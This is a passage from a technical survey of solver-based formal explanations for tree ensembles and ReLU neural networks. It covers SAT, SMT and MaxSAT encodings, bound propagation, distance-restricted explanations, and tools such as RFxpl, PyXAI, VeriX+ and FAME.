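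Take a forest of three trees that each split once. Tree 1 votes for class 1 if f1 = 1, tree 2 if f2 = 1, and tree 3 if f3 = 1. The majority decides, so x = (1,1,1) is in class 1 with three votes. Let y1, y2 and y3 stand for the votes. The first group of constraints is then y1 = f1, y2 = f2 and y3 = f3. The forest outputs class 0 if no two trees vote for class 1:

(not y1 or not y2) and (not y1 or not y3) and (not y2 or not y3)

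For the candidate {f1, f2}, the solver sets f1 = f2 = 1, which makes y1 and y2 true and the first clause false. The formula is unsatisfiable, so {f1, f2} is a sufficient reason. The solver finds this without assigning f3 a value. For the candidate {f1}, only y1 is true at first. The first two clauses then force y2 and y3 to be false, so f2 = f3 = 0. This assignment satisfies every constraint and gives the counterexample (1,0,0), which gets only one vote.

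The deletion algorithm repeats this query for each feature in turn. Only the second group of constraints changes, so the program encodes the forest once and the solver can reuse information from earlier checks.

### Encoding a random forest

Izza and Marques-Silva showed in 2021 how to encode the whole query for a random forest in propositional logic, so that an ordinary SAT solver can answer it. The encoding must handle numerical features and vote counting.

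A tree compares a numerical feature with thresholds, so only the feature's position relative to those thresholds matters. The encoding collects all of a feature's thresholds from the forest, uses them to split the feature's range into intervals, and assigns one Boolean variable to each interval. In one example, a forest of three trees predicts heart disease from blocked arteries, blood circulation, chest pain and weight, and the only threshold for weight is 75. For a patient who weighs 70, the encoding therefore records only that the weight is at most 75. An explanation that fixes the weight at 70 would hold for every weight up to 75.

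Each path in a tree becomes an implication from the conditions on the path to the tree's vote. For example, the first tree votes "yes" if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain. Further clauses ensure that each tree votes for exactly one class.

Counting votes is harder to express. With 100 trees and two classes, a direct encoding of "at most 50 trees vote for class 1" needs a clause for every set of 51 trees, or about 10²⁹ clauses. Izza and Marques-Silva instead use cardinality networks, which need far fewer clauses because they add helper variables for intermediate results.

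With more than two classes, the solver has to compare two counts. For M trees, class k gets more votes than class j exactly when

(trees that vote for k) + (trees that do not vote for j) ≥ M + 1

This turns the comparison into a single count. If a tie goes to k, M is enough. A forest with K classes would need K − 1 such comparisons, one for each rival of the predicted class. The encoding reduces this to two by letting the solver choose the rival. One comparison covers rivals that win ties against the predicted class, and the other covers rivals that lose ties.

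Izza and Marques-Silva implemented the method in a tool called RFxpl and tested it on 32 datasets, with 100 trees per forest and depths from 3 to 8. They used a dual-core laptop. The table gives the time to find one abductive explanation on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Nodes in the forest | Average (s) | Longest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 2,096 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
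| Biodegradation | 41 | 2 | 4,420 | 0.29 | 2.27 |
| Pendigits | 16 | 10 | 12,004 | 0.94 | 4.11 |
| Letter | 16 | 26 | 44,304 | 1.61 | 6.91 |
| Karhunen | 64 | 10 | 6,198 | 2.78 | 14.64 |

RFxpl's average runtime was below one second on all but three datasets, and the slowest cases had many classes. RFxpl was faster than Anchors on 8,438 of 8,746 instances, even though Anchors doesn't guarantee that its explanations hold across the feature space.

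### Boosted trees and weighted votes

The leaves of boosted trees contain numbers instead of classes. With two classes, the sign of the sum of the leaves an instance reaches determines its class. Suppose the three trees above contribute ±0.9, ±0.5 and ±0.3, where the sign is positive if the tree's feature is 1. The instance (1,1,1) scores 1.7 and is in class 1. Now {f1} is sufficient, because the lowest possible score with f1 = 1 is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1. The set {f2, f3} is not sufficient, because (0,1,1) scores −0.1.

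A boosted ensemble with one split per tree and a different feature in each tree is a linear classifier. The check becomes hard when trees share features, because the worst leaf in one tree may be incompatible with the worst leaf in another. Counting votes no longer helps either, because every combination of leaves can have a different sum, whereas a hundred votes have only 101 possible totals.

Researchers therefore turned to solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine a SAT solver with a procedure for arithmetic. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes an SMT encoding. Each path in a tree becomes an implication, such as "if age ≥ 30 and income < 50k, then the first tree's output is 1", and a linear inequality on the sum of the outputs expresses the class.

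An early tool of this kind, XPlainer, could also test explanations from other programs. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) describes how a single solver call either confirms such an explanation or returns a counterexample. Most of the heuristic explanations in its experiments were wrong over the full feature space.

In 2022, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues reported in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* that the linear inequality makes the SMT approach scale poorly, and they replaced the inequality with an optimization problem. A MaxSAT solver satisfies a set of hard constraints and maximizes the total weight of the optional constraints it satisfies. Here, the hard constraints describe the trees and the fixed features, and the weights measure how much each leaf favors the rival class. The solver looks for the completion that is worst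 for the predicted class.

In the example, switching the votes of the three trees would lower the score by 1.8, 1.0 and 0.6. With f1 fixed, the solver can lower the score by at most 1.6, which is less than the 1.7 needed to bring it to zero. With f2 and f3 fixed, it can lower the score by 1.8 and finds the counterexample. The check needs only the sign of the result, so the solver can stop as soon as it finds a negative score or proves that none exists. On a wide range of datasets, the MaxSAT method matched or outperformed the earlier solver-based explainers.

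As an alternative to general solvers, Törnblom (2023), in *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles*, presented a checking procedure built specifically for tree ensembles and reported that it was several orders of magnitude faster than other approaches. Törnblom also used it to find explanations with the lowest total cost, where features can have different costs.

The worst score also gives a minimum confidence. Boosted trees often convert the score s into a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is about 85% for (1,1,1). But {f1} guarantees a score of only 0.1, or about 52% confidence. Chagas and colleagues found that ordinary abductive explanations often cover such uncertain decisions, and they propose requiring a minimum confidence as well. For example, a lender who wants at least 70% would get {f1, f2}, which guarantees 75%. In their experiments, this requirement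 made explanations only modestly longer.

### Majoritary reasons

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, found a way to explain random forests without solver calls. A majoritary reason is a set of features that guarantees the votes of some fixed majority of the trees, and loses this property if any feature is removed. The deletion algorithm finds a majoritary reason quickly because it can check each tree separately in polynomial time. It tries removing each feature in turn, counts the trees whose votes the remaining features guarantee, and leaves the feature out if these trees are still a majority.

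A majoritary reason is always sufficient, but it may contain redundant features, because different completions can have different majorities. Consider a forest of three trees:

- tree 1 votes for class 1 if f1 = 1 and f2 = 1
- tree 2 votes for class 1 if f1 = 1 and f2 = 0
- tree 3 always votes for class 1

For x = (1,1), the set {f1} is sufficient because trees 1 and 3 form the majority when f2 is 1, and trees 2 and 3 do when f2 is 0. But f1 alone guarantees only tree 3's vote, so the only majoritary reason is {f1, f2}.

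Audemard and colleagues prove that, with three or more trees, every majoritary reason for a decision can have arbitrarily many more features than any abductive explanation. In their experiments, however, majoritary reasons were on average slightly smaller than the abductive explanations they computed. This is possible because a subset-minimal explanation need not be a smallest one. They also used a MaxSAT solver to search for the smallest majoritary reasons, which were typically much smaller than the other explanations. Finding a smallest majoritary reason is NP-complete, while finding a smallest abductive explanation for a forest is Σ2-complete.

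A program can also combine the two methods by first computing a majoritary reason and then running the deletion algorithm on it with a SAT solver to remove redundant features. The solver only has to test the few features in the majoritary reason.

### Why solvers succeed and where they fail

A co-NP-complete problem is hard on some inputs, but a solver only needs to handle the inputs it is given. Modern SAT solvers alternate between choosing a value for a variable and deriving what follows from it. When a choice leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination throughout the search. A short clause can eliminate an enormous number of completions.

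Tree ensembles suit this method well because fixing a feature immediately rules out every path that contradicts its value, often in many trees. The deletion algorithm also begins with nearly all features fixed, so its first queries require little search. On the letter dataset, the slowest query that confirmed a candidate took 3.3 seconds, and the slowest that found a counterexample took 2.0 seconds.

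Solvers have also become much faster. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s for mixed-integer linear programming, a related type of optimization. Better hardware accounts for part of this, and they credit the rest to decades of small improvements rather than any single technique.

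In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution, the form of reasoning at the core of SAT solvers, needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one pigeon each. These pigeonhole formulas can be turned into random forests, so a solver that relies on resolution takes exponential time on some forests, however it is tuned and even if P = NP. Trained forests can also be too hard. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as the number and depth of the trees grow, and it explains a simpler kind of model instead, an ensemble of rules.

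### Compiling a forest into a circuit

Another approach is to do the hard work once per forest instead of once per query. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, compile a forest into circuits that describe which instances belong to each class. To count the votes, they use a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that moves the 1s ahead of the 0s. For single bits, the larger of two values is their "or" and the smaller is their "and". With three votes a, b and c, the second value in sorted order is

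(a and b) or (c and (a or b))

which is 1 exactly when at least two trees vote for the class. Replacing each vote with the formula for its tree gives a circuit that contains only the features.

This step is fast, taking at most about seven seconds on 19 datasets and at most 324 seconds when Ji and Darwiche increased the number of trees to 1,000. But checking an explanation on the resulting circuit is still hard, because the circuit is only a compact description of the forest. A second step converts the circuit into decision graphs in which no path contains contradictory conditions, which can greatly increase the size. From these graphs, an algorithm can quickly derive a formula called the complete reason, whose prime implicants are all the abductive explanations of a decision.

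The table gives results for trees of depth at most 4. Compilation times are averages per class, and the last two columns are averages per instance.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Compilation (s) | Explanations | Listing them all (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |
| Ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,228 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| Ring | 20 | 25 | 512 | 132 | 7.4 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 455 | 761 | 77 |
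| Wine | 13 | 25 | 3,155 | 40 | 1.3 |

For ionosphere, Ji and Darwiche compiled only 16 trees, while RFxpl explained decisions of a 100-tree forest in a fraction of a second. The comparison favours RFxpl partly because it computed one explanation per instance rather than all of them. On ann-thyroid, both studies used 100 trees of depth 4, and RFxpl needed 0.13 seconds per explanation. If we ignore the difference in hardware, a user who wants one explanation per decision would therefore have to explain more than ten thousand decisions before compilation saved time. Compilation makes more sense for someone who wants every explanation, or other information such as the number of features that must change to flip a decision, which averaged below two on every dataset.

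### Many-valued features and answer sets

Other recent work changes the solver's language. A SAT solver only has Boolean variables, so the encoding represents a feature with four values by four variables and adds clauses to ensure that exactly one is true. *Dsat* (Zhang, Zhou and Darwiche, 2026) shows that this can prevent the solver from drawing simple conclusions. Suppose an applicant must be salaried or retired, or live in the north or east, and we know that the applicant is self-employed or unemployed. The applicant must then live in the north or east. But in the standard Boolean encoding, every clause still has at least two open literals, so the solver cannot derive anything until it guesses a value.

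Dsat is a SAT solver that works directly on sets of values, so it draws this conclusion in one step. Features with many values are common in tree ensembles, where a numerical feature with 20 thresholds has 21 intervals. Zhang and colleagues describe explanation as one of the main motivations for Dsat, but it is a general-purpose solver and not a ready-made explainer.

In answer set programming, the user writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) uses about a dozen rules to describe the paths, the votes and the desired type of explanation. Adding a preference, such as avoiding a certain feature, takes only one more rule. In tests on 20 datasets, the method was good at listing majoritary reasons but struggled with large forests. For boosted trees, it supports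 only "tree-specific" explanations, not abductive ones. Like majoritary reasons, tree-specific explanations consider each tree's worst leaf separately.

MaxSAT solvers can also make explanations broader. An abductive explanation fixes a feature at one value, such as "age = 25", but the decision might be the same for every age from 6 to 30. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025), Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues sought explanations that use such ranges to cover as much of the feature space as possible.

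### Tools

Three tools implement these methods for tree ensembles.

| Tool | Models | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFxpl | random forests | SAT | sufficient and subset-minimal |
| XReason | boosted trees and other tree ensembles | SMT or MaxSAT | sufficient and subset-minimal |
| PyXAI | decision trees, random forests, boosted trees | varies with the type of explanation | depends on the type: majoritary reasons are sufficient but may have redundant features |

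XReason is the successor to XPlainer and gained its MaxSAT method in 2022. PyXAI offers the widest choice of explanation types, so its users have to know which one they are requesting.

Each guarantee applies to the model as the tool encodes it, which may differ from the model in use. For example, scikit-learn's random forests average the class probabilities that the trees estimate instead of counting votes. Izza and Marques-Silva modified the library to use majority voting before they ran their experiments, so RFxpl's guarantee does not apply to a standard scikit-learn forest. Rounding causes a similar problem for boosted trees, because an SMT solver adds numbers exactly while the deployed model uses floating-point arithmetic. The two can give different classes for an instance whose score is very close to zero.

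### Bugs in explainers

In 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva tested PyXAI. Their paper, *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, reported some explanations that were not sufficient and many more that were not minimal. PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They confirmed and fixed one bug, which affected random forests when equal numbers of trees voted for each class.

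A tie can cause such an error in a forest of two trees. Tree 1 votes for class 1 if f1 = 1, tree 2 does so if f2 = 1, and ties go to class 0. For x = (1,1), the set {f1} is not sufficient, because (1,0) produces a tie. But if the solver searches only for a completion in which more than half of the trees vote for class 0, it finds none and wrongly confirms {f1}. The formula in Audemard and colleagues' 2021 paper has this flaw when the number of trees is even. In a tie, Izza and Marques-Silva pick the first class in alphabetical order, while Ji and Darwiche let the instance belong to both classes.

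The developers attribute most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. PyXAI looks for minimal sets of the conditions that appear in the trees, such as "age > 5", and not for minimal sets of features. Their example is a model that approves a medication if the patient is older than 5 and is either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the only abductive explanation in terms of features is {age}, because every 25-year-old gets the medication. PyXAI returns two explanations:

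- older than 5 and at most 30
- older than 5 and unvaccinated

The second explanation also covers unvaccinated patients over 30, whom "age = 25" does not cover, although it looks redundant because it adds a feature that {age} does not need. The developers are right that this is a legitimate kind of explanation, but it would still mislead a user who expects a subset-minimal set of features.

Conditions on the same feature are connected, since anyone older than 30 is also older than 5. PyXAI lists such connections in a "domain theory". In their reply, the developers also say that two incorrect contrastive explanations in the test disappear when the domain theory is taken into account, so users should make sure that it is.

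### Proofs that others can check

A counterexample is easy to verify, but a solver that reports "unsatisfiable" might have missed a solution because of a bug. Many solvers can therefore write a proof that a much simpler program checks. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) notes that the annual SAT competition has required such proofs for years. The most common format is DRAT, and *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) describes how proof logging has spread from SAT to MaxSAT and other types of solver.

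In its basic form, the proof is a list of new clauses that ends in a contradiction. Take the clauses (p or q), (p or not q), (not p or q) and (not p or not q). The proof has two steps:

1. Add the clause "p". If p were false, the first clause would make q true and the second would make it false.
2. Derive a contradiction. Since p is true, the third clause makes q true and the fourth makes it false.

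The checker verifies each step by following such forced values, without guessing. But if NP and co-NP differ, some proofs are still too long to check quickly.

SMT proofs also have to justify arithmetic. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes an extension of the SMT solver z3 that writes a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer. For linear arithmetic, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality, and the checker confirms that the weighted sum is contradictory. In the boosted example with f1 fixed, the outputs of the three trees are at least 0.9, −0.5 and −0.3. Adding these inequalities gives a total of at least 0.1, which contradicts a negative score. z3 marks any step it cannot justify as a hole, and the checker does not certify an answer that depends on a hole.

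These proofs show only that the formula has no solution, not that it matches the original problem. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* calls this remaining uncertainty a "trust gap". With the tie-breaking error above, the solver would produce a valid proof that {f1} is sufficient, because the formula is unsatisfiable. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, argues that formal guarantees matter only if people can validate the explainers, and mentions some early work on certifying them.

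Until certified explainers are widely available, a user can test each confirmed explanation by running the deployed model on random completions of it. In the two-tree forest, half of the completions of {f1} are counterexamples, so this test would expose the error almost immediately. It would probably miss an error with far fewer counterexamples. A second explainer with an independently written encoding might catch such an error, provided that both explainers use the same tie-breaking rule and the same definition of an explanation.

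## Solvers for neural networks

A program checks an explanation of a neural network's decision by translating each unit into linear constraints with one yes/no choice, then using a solver to search for a counterexample. Searching the whole feature space takes too long for all but small networks, so most recent work considers only small changes to the instance, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

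### From a network to constraints

A ReLU unit is active if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and it outputs that sum. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs 0. Both phases are linear, so one binary variable is enough to describe the unit.

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, illustrate their method with a network of two inputs and two hidden units. We can treat it as a lender's network. Its inputs are an applicant's income, between 0 and 0.7, and debts, between 0.2 and 0.5, both in units of $100,000. It computes:

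- u = relu(income + debts)
- v = relu(income − debts)
- approval score = u + v
- rejection score = u − v

The network approves an applicant if the approval score is strictly higher, which happens exactly when income exceeds debts. The applicant whose decision we want to explain has an income of 0.7 and debts of 0.2. The scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network approves the application.

For the unit v, the weighted sum s = income − debts lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Let the binary variable z be 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. Four inequalities then describe the unit:

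- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ s
- v ≤ 0.5z
- v ≤ s + 0.5(1 − z)

If z = 1, the second and fourth inequalities together imply v = s, and the first then holds only if s is not negative. If z = 0, the first and third imply v = 0, and the second then holds only if s is not positive. For the applicant, s = 0.5, so the only solution is z = 1 and v = 0.5. The two constants 0.5 come from the upper and lower bounds on s, so the encoding needs such bounds for every unit.

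As with tree ensembles, the full query also fixes the candidate features and requires another class to score at least as high as the predicted one, so any solution is a counterexample.

### Searching for a counterexample

Once every unit's phase is known, only linear inequalities remain, which are quick to solve. But a network with 48 hidden units has up to 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) combinations of phases. Three types of solver are designed to avoid checking every combination.

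A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1. If this relaxed problem has no solution, there is no counterexample. Otherwise, the solver picks a z with a fractional value, sets it to 0 and to 1 in turn, and repeats the process in each case.

An SMT solver lets its SAT solver choose the phases and learns a new clause whenever the resulting inequalities contradict each other.

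Dedicated verifiers such as Marabou work on the network directly. They treat ReLU as a basic operation and split a unit into its two phases only when necessary.

To test whether the applicant's debts alone guarantee approval, a solver fixes debts at 0.2 and lets income vary. When z = 0, the unit v outputs 0 and income can be anything up to 0.2. An income of 0.1 gives both classes a score of 0.3, so the network does not approve, and {debts} is not sufficient.

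A solver does not need arithmetic to explain networks with very simple weights. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) study networks whose units only send pulses of 0 or 1 and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1. Such a network translates into propositional logic, so a SAT solver can compute its abductive explanations. These restrictions reduce accuracy. The best network in the paper for recognizing all ten handwritten digits had 128 hidden units and correctly classified 92% of the test images.

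### Bound propagation

Many units have only one possible phase once some features are fixed. Bound propagation finds such units without search. It starts with an interval for each input and computes an interval for each unit, layer by layer. To add two intervals, it adds their lower ends and their upper ends. To subtract an interval, it swaps the interval's ends, changes their signs, and adds the result. ReLU replaces negative ends with 0.

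The table shows the result for the lender's network when one of the two features is free.

| Quantity | Income 0.7, debts free | Debts 0.2, income free |
|---|---|---|
| income + debts | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| income − debts | 0.2 to 0.5 | **−0.2 to 0.5** |
| u | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| v | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Approval score | 1.1 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| Rejection score | 0.4 to 1.0 | −0.3 to 0.9 |

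With income fixed, the lowest possible approval score is higher than the highest possible rejection score, so {income} is sufficient and no solver is needed. With debts fixed, the score intervals overlap, but a counterexample may not exist because the intervals can be wider than the true ranges. For example, when both features are free, the method gives an approval score of up to 1.7, although the true maximum is 1.4. The bound is too high because the method adds the highest u to the highest v, which require different debts (0.5 and 0.2, respectively).

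A "yes" from bound propagation is therefore reliable, but any other result is inconclusive. Even then, the intervals help the solver. The unit u is active in both columns, so its binary variable can be removed. For v, fixing debts at 0.2 raises the lower bound on s from −0.5 to −0.2. When s = 0, the true value of v is 0, but the relaxed problem allowed values up to 0.25. The new bound lowers this limit to 0.14, so the relaxed problem has fewer false solutions.

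### Results over the whole feature space

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues presented the first solver-based explanations of neural networks, which they computed with the deletion algorithm. Gomes and colleagues reran this method on networks with three to eight layers of 3 to 16 units each and compared it with their own version, which tries bound propagation before each query. If that fails, their version tightens the constraints and removes binary variables before calling the MILP solver. The table gives the average time to explain one decision.

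| Dataset | Features | Layers × units | Original method (s) | With bound propagation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60 | 6 × 8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Sonar | 60 | 8 × 12 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Digits | 64 | 3 × 8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Digits | 64 | 6 × 12 | 19.5 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | 784 | 4 × 8 | 73 | 122 |
| MNIST | 784 | 6 × 8 | 459 | 126 |

The original method took more than seven minutes per image on a network with about fifty units. Bound propagation cut this to about two minutes but took longer than the original method on the smaller networks. Both methods return the same explanations, which are sufficient over the whole feature space and subset-minimal.

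For the largest MNIST network, the solver's total time over 20 images fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 seconds, but the whole run took 2,513 seconds. Gomes and colleagues describe the overhead of their extra steps as minimal, yet almost all of the remaining time was spent outside the solver. The run took about 0.16 seconds per feature on a tiny network, so a better implementation could probably be much faster.

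Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, tighten the bounds differently, by cutting a feature's range in half and checking each half separately. Suppose a unit computes −x1 + 2x2, where x1 lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. The sum ranges from −0.3 to 0.8, so the unit can be in either phase. In the half where x2 is at least 0.35, the sum is never negative, so the unit needs no binary variable there. The candidate is sufficient only if neither half contains a counterexample.

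Slicing k features creates 2ᵏ subproblems, so Queiroz and colleagues sliced at most three, chosen at random. On networks with four layers of 16 units, slicing three features reduced the total time by 40% for a heart disease dataset and 37% for a credit dataset, but increased it by 35% for a hepatitis dataset. Slicing never helped on networks with two layers. The speed-ups were largest where slicing removed many binary variables, so choosing features to remove more of these variables might work better than choosing at random. The guarantee and subset-minimality are again the same as for the original method.

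### Explanations within a distance ε

Most work on larger networks restricts the completions. A set S is sufficient within distance ε if no instance that meets both of these conditions gets a different class from x:

1. it agrees with x on S
2. it differs from x by at most ε on every other feature

For images with brightness values from 0 to 1, a typical ε is 0.05. A minimal set of this kind is a distance-restricted abductive explanation. The restriction makes the intervals in bound propagation much narrower, so more units have a known phase. It also lets researchers use existing robustness verification tools, which check that no change of at most ε to any of the features alters the decision.

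The explanation depends on ε. For the applicant with an income of 0.7 and debts of 0.2, the minimal sets are:

| ε | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| below 0.25 | ∅ |
| from 0.25 to just below 0.5 | {income} and {debts} |
| 0.5 or more | {income} |

Below 0.25, income stays above debts even if both features move as far as they can in the unfavourable direction. The decision is therefore robust, and the empty set is an explanation for any robust decision. This explanation is correct but uninformative, because it does not identify any feature as responsible for the approval.

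Checking remains hard in the worst case even if features can change by at most ε, for any fixed ε above zero. The hardness proof for ReLU networks uses the instance where every feature is 0 and lets the features vary between 0 and 1. If they can only rise to ε, we can divide the input weights by ε. The new network then behaves between 0 and ε exactly as the old one did between 0 and 1, so the restricted check is as hard as the original.

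Finding a smallest set is harder still. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that this problem is Σ2-complete for ReLU networks under distance-restricted sufficiency, with either discrete or continuous features. Even approximating the smallest size to within a factor slightly below √n is Σ2-hard.

### What the restriction costs the user

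A set that is sufficient over the whole feature space is also sufficient within every ε, but a set that is sufficient within a particular ε may not be sufficient over the whole space. With ε = 0.3, {debts} is an explanation of the applicant's approval, but it applies only to people whose income is within 0.3 of the applicant's. The network rejects a person with the same debts, 0.2, if their income is 0.1.

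Under the restricted guarantee with ε = 0.05, each free pixel in an image can vary over at most a tenth of its range. If 500 pixels are free, the guarantee covers at most one part in 10⁵⁰⁰ of the completions by volume. A user can therefore conclude only that nearly identical images with the same fixed pixels get the class 7, not that all images with those pixels do.

The restriction is also unsuitable for yes/no features. If their values are 0 and 1, an ε below 1 does not let them change, so the empty set explains every decision. With numerical features, the result depends on the units, because a change of 0.05 may be large for income but trivial for age.

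The restriction is easier to defend for images, because most completions over the whole space look like noise, and a user may care more about slight changes in lighting or deliberate tampering. But the explanation then covers only why the decision is stable near one image, a narrower question than why the network made it.

### VeriX and VeriX+

Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett applied the deletion algorithm to distance-restricted explanations in *VeriX* (2022), with Marabou as the checker. VeriX first tests the pixels to which the output is least sensitive, because the order of the tests affects the size of the explanation.

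In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), they and Xiaofu Li improved the method. The new version, VeriX+, uses a binary search to free features in blocks, which takes fewer queries than testing them one at a time and gives the same result. It can also use QuickXplain, which can find smaller explanations but takes longer.

Both tools return sets that are sufficient within ε. The sets are also subset-minimal if Marabou answers every query. If a query times out, or the user chooses a faster but incomplete verifier, the tool has to keep a feature that may be unnecessary. The set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

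### FAME

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation is supposed to reveal that. Their method selects large groups of features to free without an order chosen in advance.

Testing features separately does not show that they can be freed together. In the lender's formula (f1 and f2) or (f3 and f4), with all four features at 1, either f1 or f3 can vary alone without changing the decision, but if both vary, the decision can change. A program therefore has to check the combined effect of all the features it frees.

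FAME does this with linear bounds. For each rival class, bound propagation produces a linear function that is never lower than the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. If the bound is tight enough, the function is negative at the instance, and its distance from zero is the margin for that class. FAME adds up the most that each feature in a group can raise the function within ε. If the total stays within the margin for every rival class, FAME can free the whole group at once.

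In an example by Boumazouza and colleagues, there are two rival classes and three candidate features:

| | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 10 | 20 | |
| Cost of feature A | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Cost of feature B | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Cost of feature C | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

FAME considers the features in order of the largest share of any budget that each would use. It frees C and then A, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing B as well would raise the first total to 12, above its limit of 10, so B stays fixed.

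Choosing the largest possible group is a version of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard with more than two classes, but this greedy rule came close to the optimum in the experiments. Linear bounds are loose when many features can vary, so FAME begins by assuming that at most m features change and tries different values of m. After freeing a group, it recomputes the bounds and looks for another. Finally, it tests the remaining features one at a time.

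The result is sufficient within ε but may not be minimal. No single remaining feature can be freed using the bounds, though an exact solver might still free some. Running VeriX+ on the result gives a minimal set. An adversarial attack, a fast search for a small change that alters the decision, can first identify features that must stay. Unlike freeing, this can be done for many features at once, because a counterexample remains valid when more features are free.

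The table shows the average number of features and the average time in seconds on handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The networks are either fully connected (FC) or convolutional (CNN).

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
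| GTSRB-CNN | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks. Its explanations were larger on GTSRB-FC, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. The averages exclude images on which the network was robust, since their explanations would be empty. The networks are also small, and MNIST-FC has only two hidden layers of ten units each. An explanation with 225 of an image's 784 pixels is still long.

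Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a residual network with five convolutional layers on colour photographs of 1,024 pixels, with ε = 2/255. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME freed an average of 5.5 pixels with a single group and 476 when it repeatedly recomputed the bounds, which took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. The complete method adds final tests that can only free more pixels, but its reported average is 241, so the two averages probably cover different images. By either average, more than half of the pixels remained in the explanation.

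A user may worry about one particular mistake, such as confusing a stop sign with a speed limit sign, which is more dangerous than confusing it with a no-passing sign. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, rank the features by how strongly they push the network towards a class that the user names. Binary search then finds the longest initial stretch of this ranking that can vary within ε without that class scoring higher than the original one. The highlighted features can change, and all the others stay fixed. The guarantee covers only the named class, so the network could still switch to a third class.

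### Explanations as formulas

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, September 2026) returns to explanations without a distance limit. Its method looks for a formula about the features instead of a set of features. Every instance that satisfies the formula must get the class in question.

For the lender's network, the formula "income > debts" covers every approved applicant. The abductive explanation {income} covers only people whose income is exactly 0.7, because a set of features can only fix those features at their values and cannot express a relationship between them.

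The method starts from a query that has no solution, because it requires the features to have their values in x and the network to output a different class. An SMT solver proves the contradiction, and Craig interpolation extracts a formula from the proof. This formula is true of x, mentions only the features, and still rules out the network outputting a different class. The method needs only one query, whereas the deletion algorithm needs one for each feature.

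For deep networks, even this query is hard if the solver has to consider both phases of every unit. Kolárik and colleagues use the phases at x to simplify it in two ways:

- **Guiding** makes the solver try each unit's phase at x first, but it can still consider the other one.
- **Fixing** replaces a unit with the linear function for its phase at x. The explanation must then include the condition under which the unit is in that phase.

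Both u and v are active for the applicant. Fixing them adds the conditions "income + debts > 0" and "income − debts > 0". The approval score then exceeds the rejection score by 2 × (income − debts), which is positive under the second condition. In this case, fixing both units gives the exact boundary between approval and rejection.

In larger networks, fixing every unit can be too restrictive. A hybrid version first uses an attack to find a similar instance of another class. It leaves units unfixed if they change phase between the two instances, because they may be important for describing the boundary.

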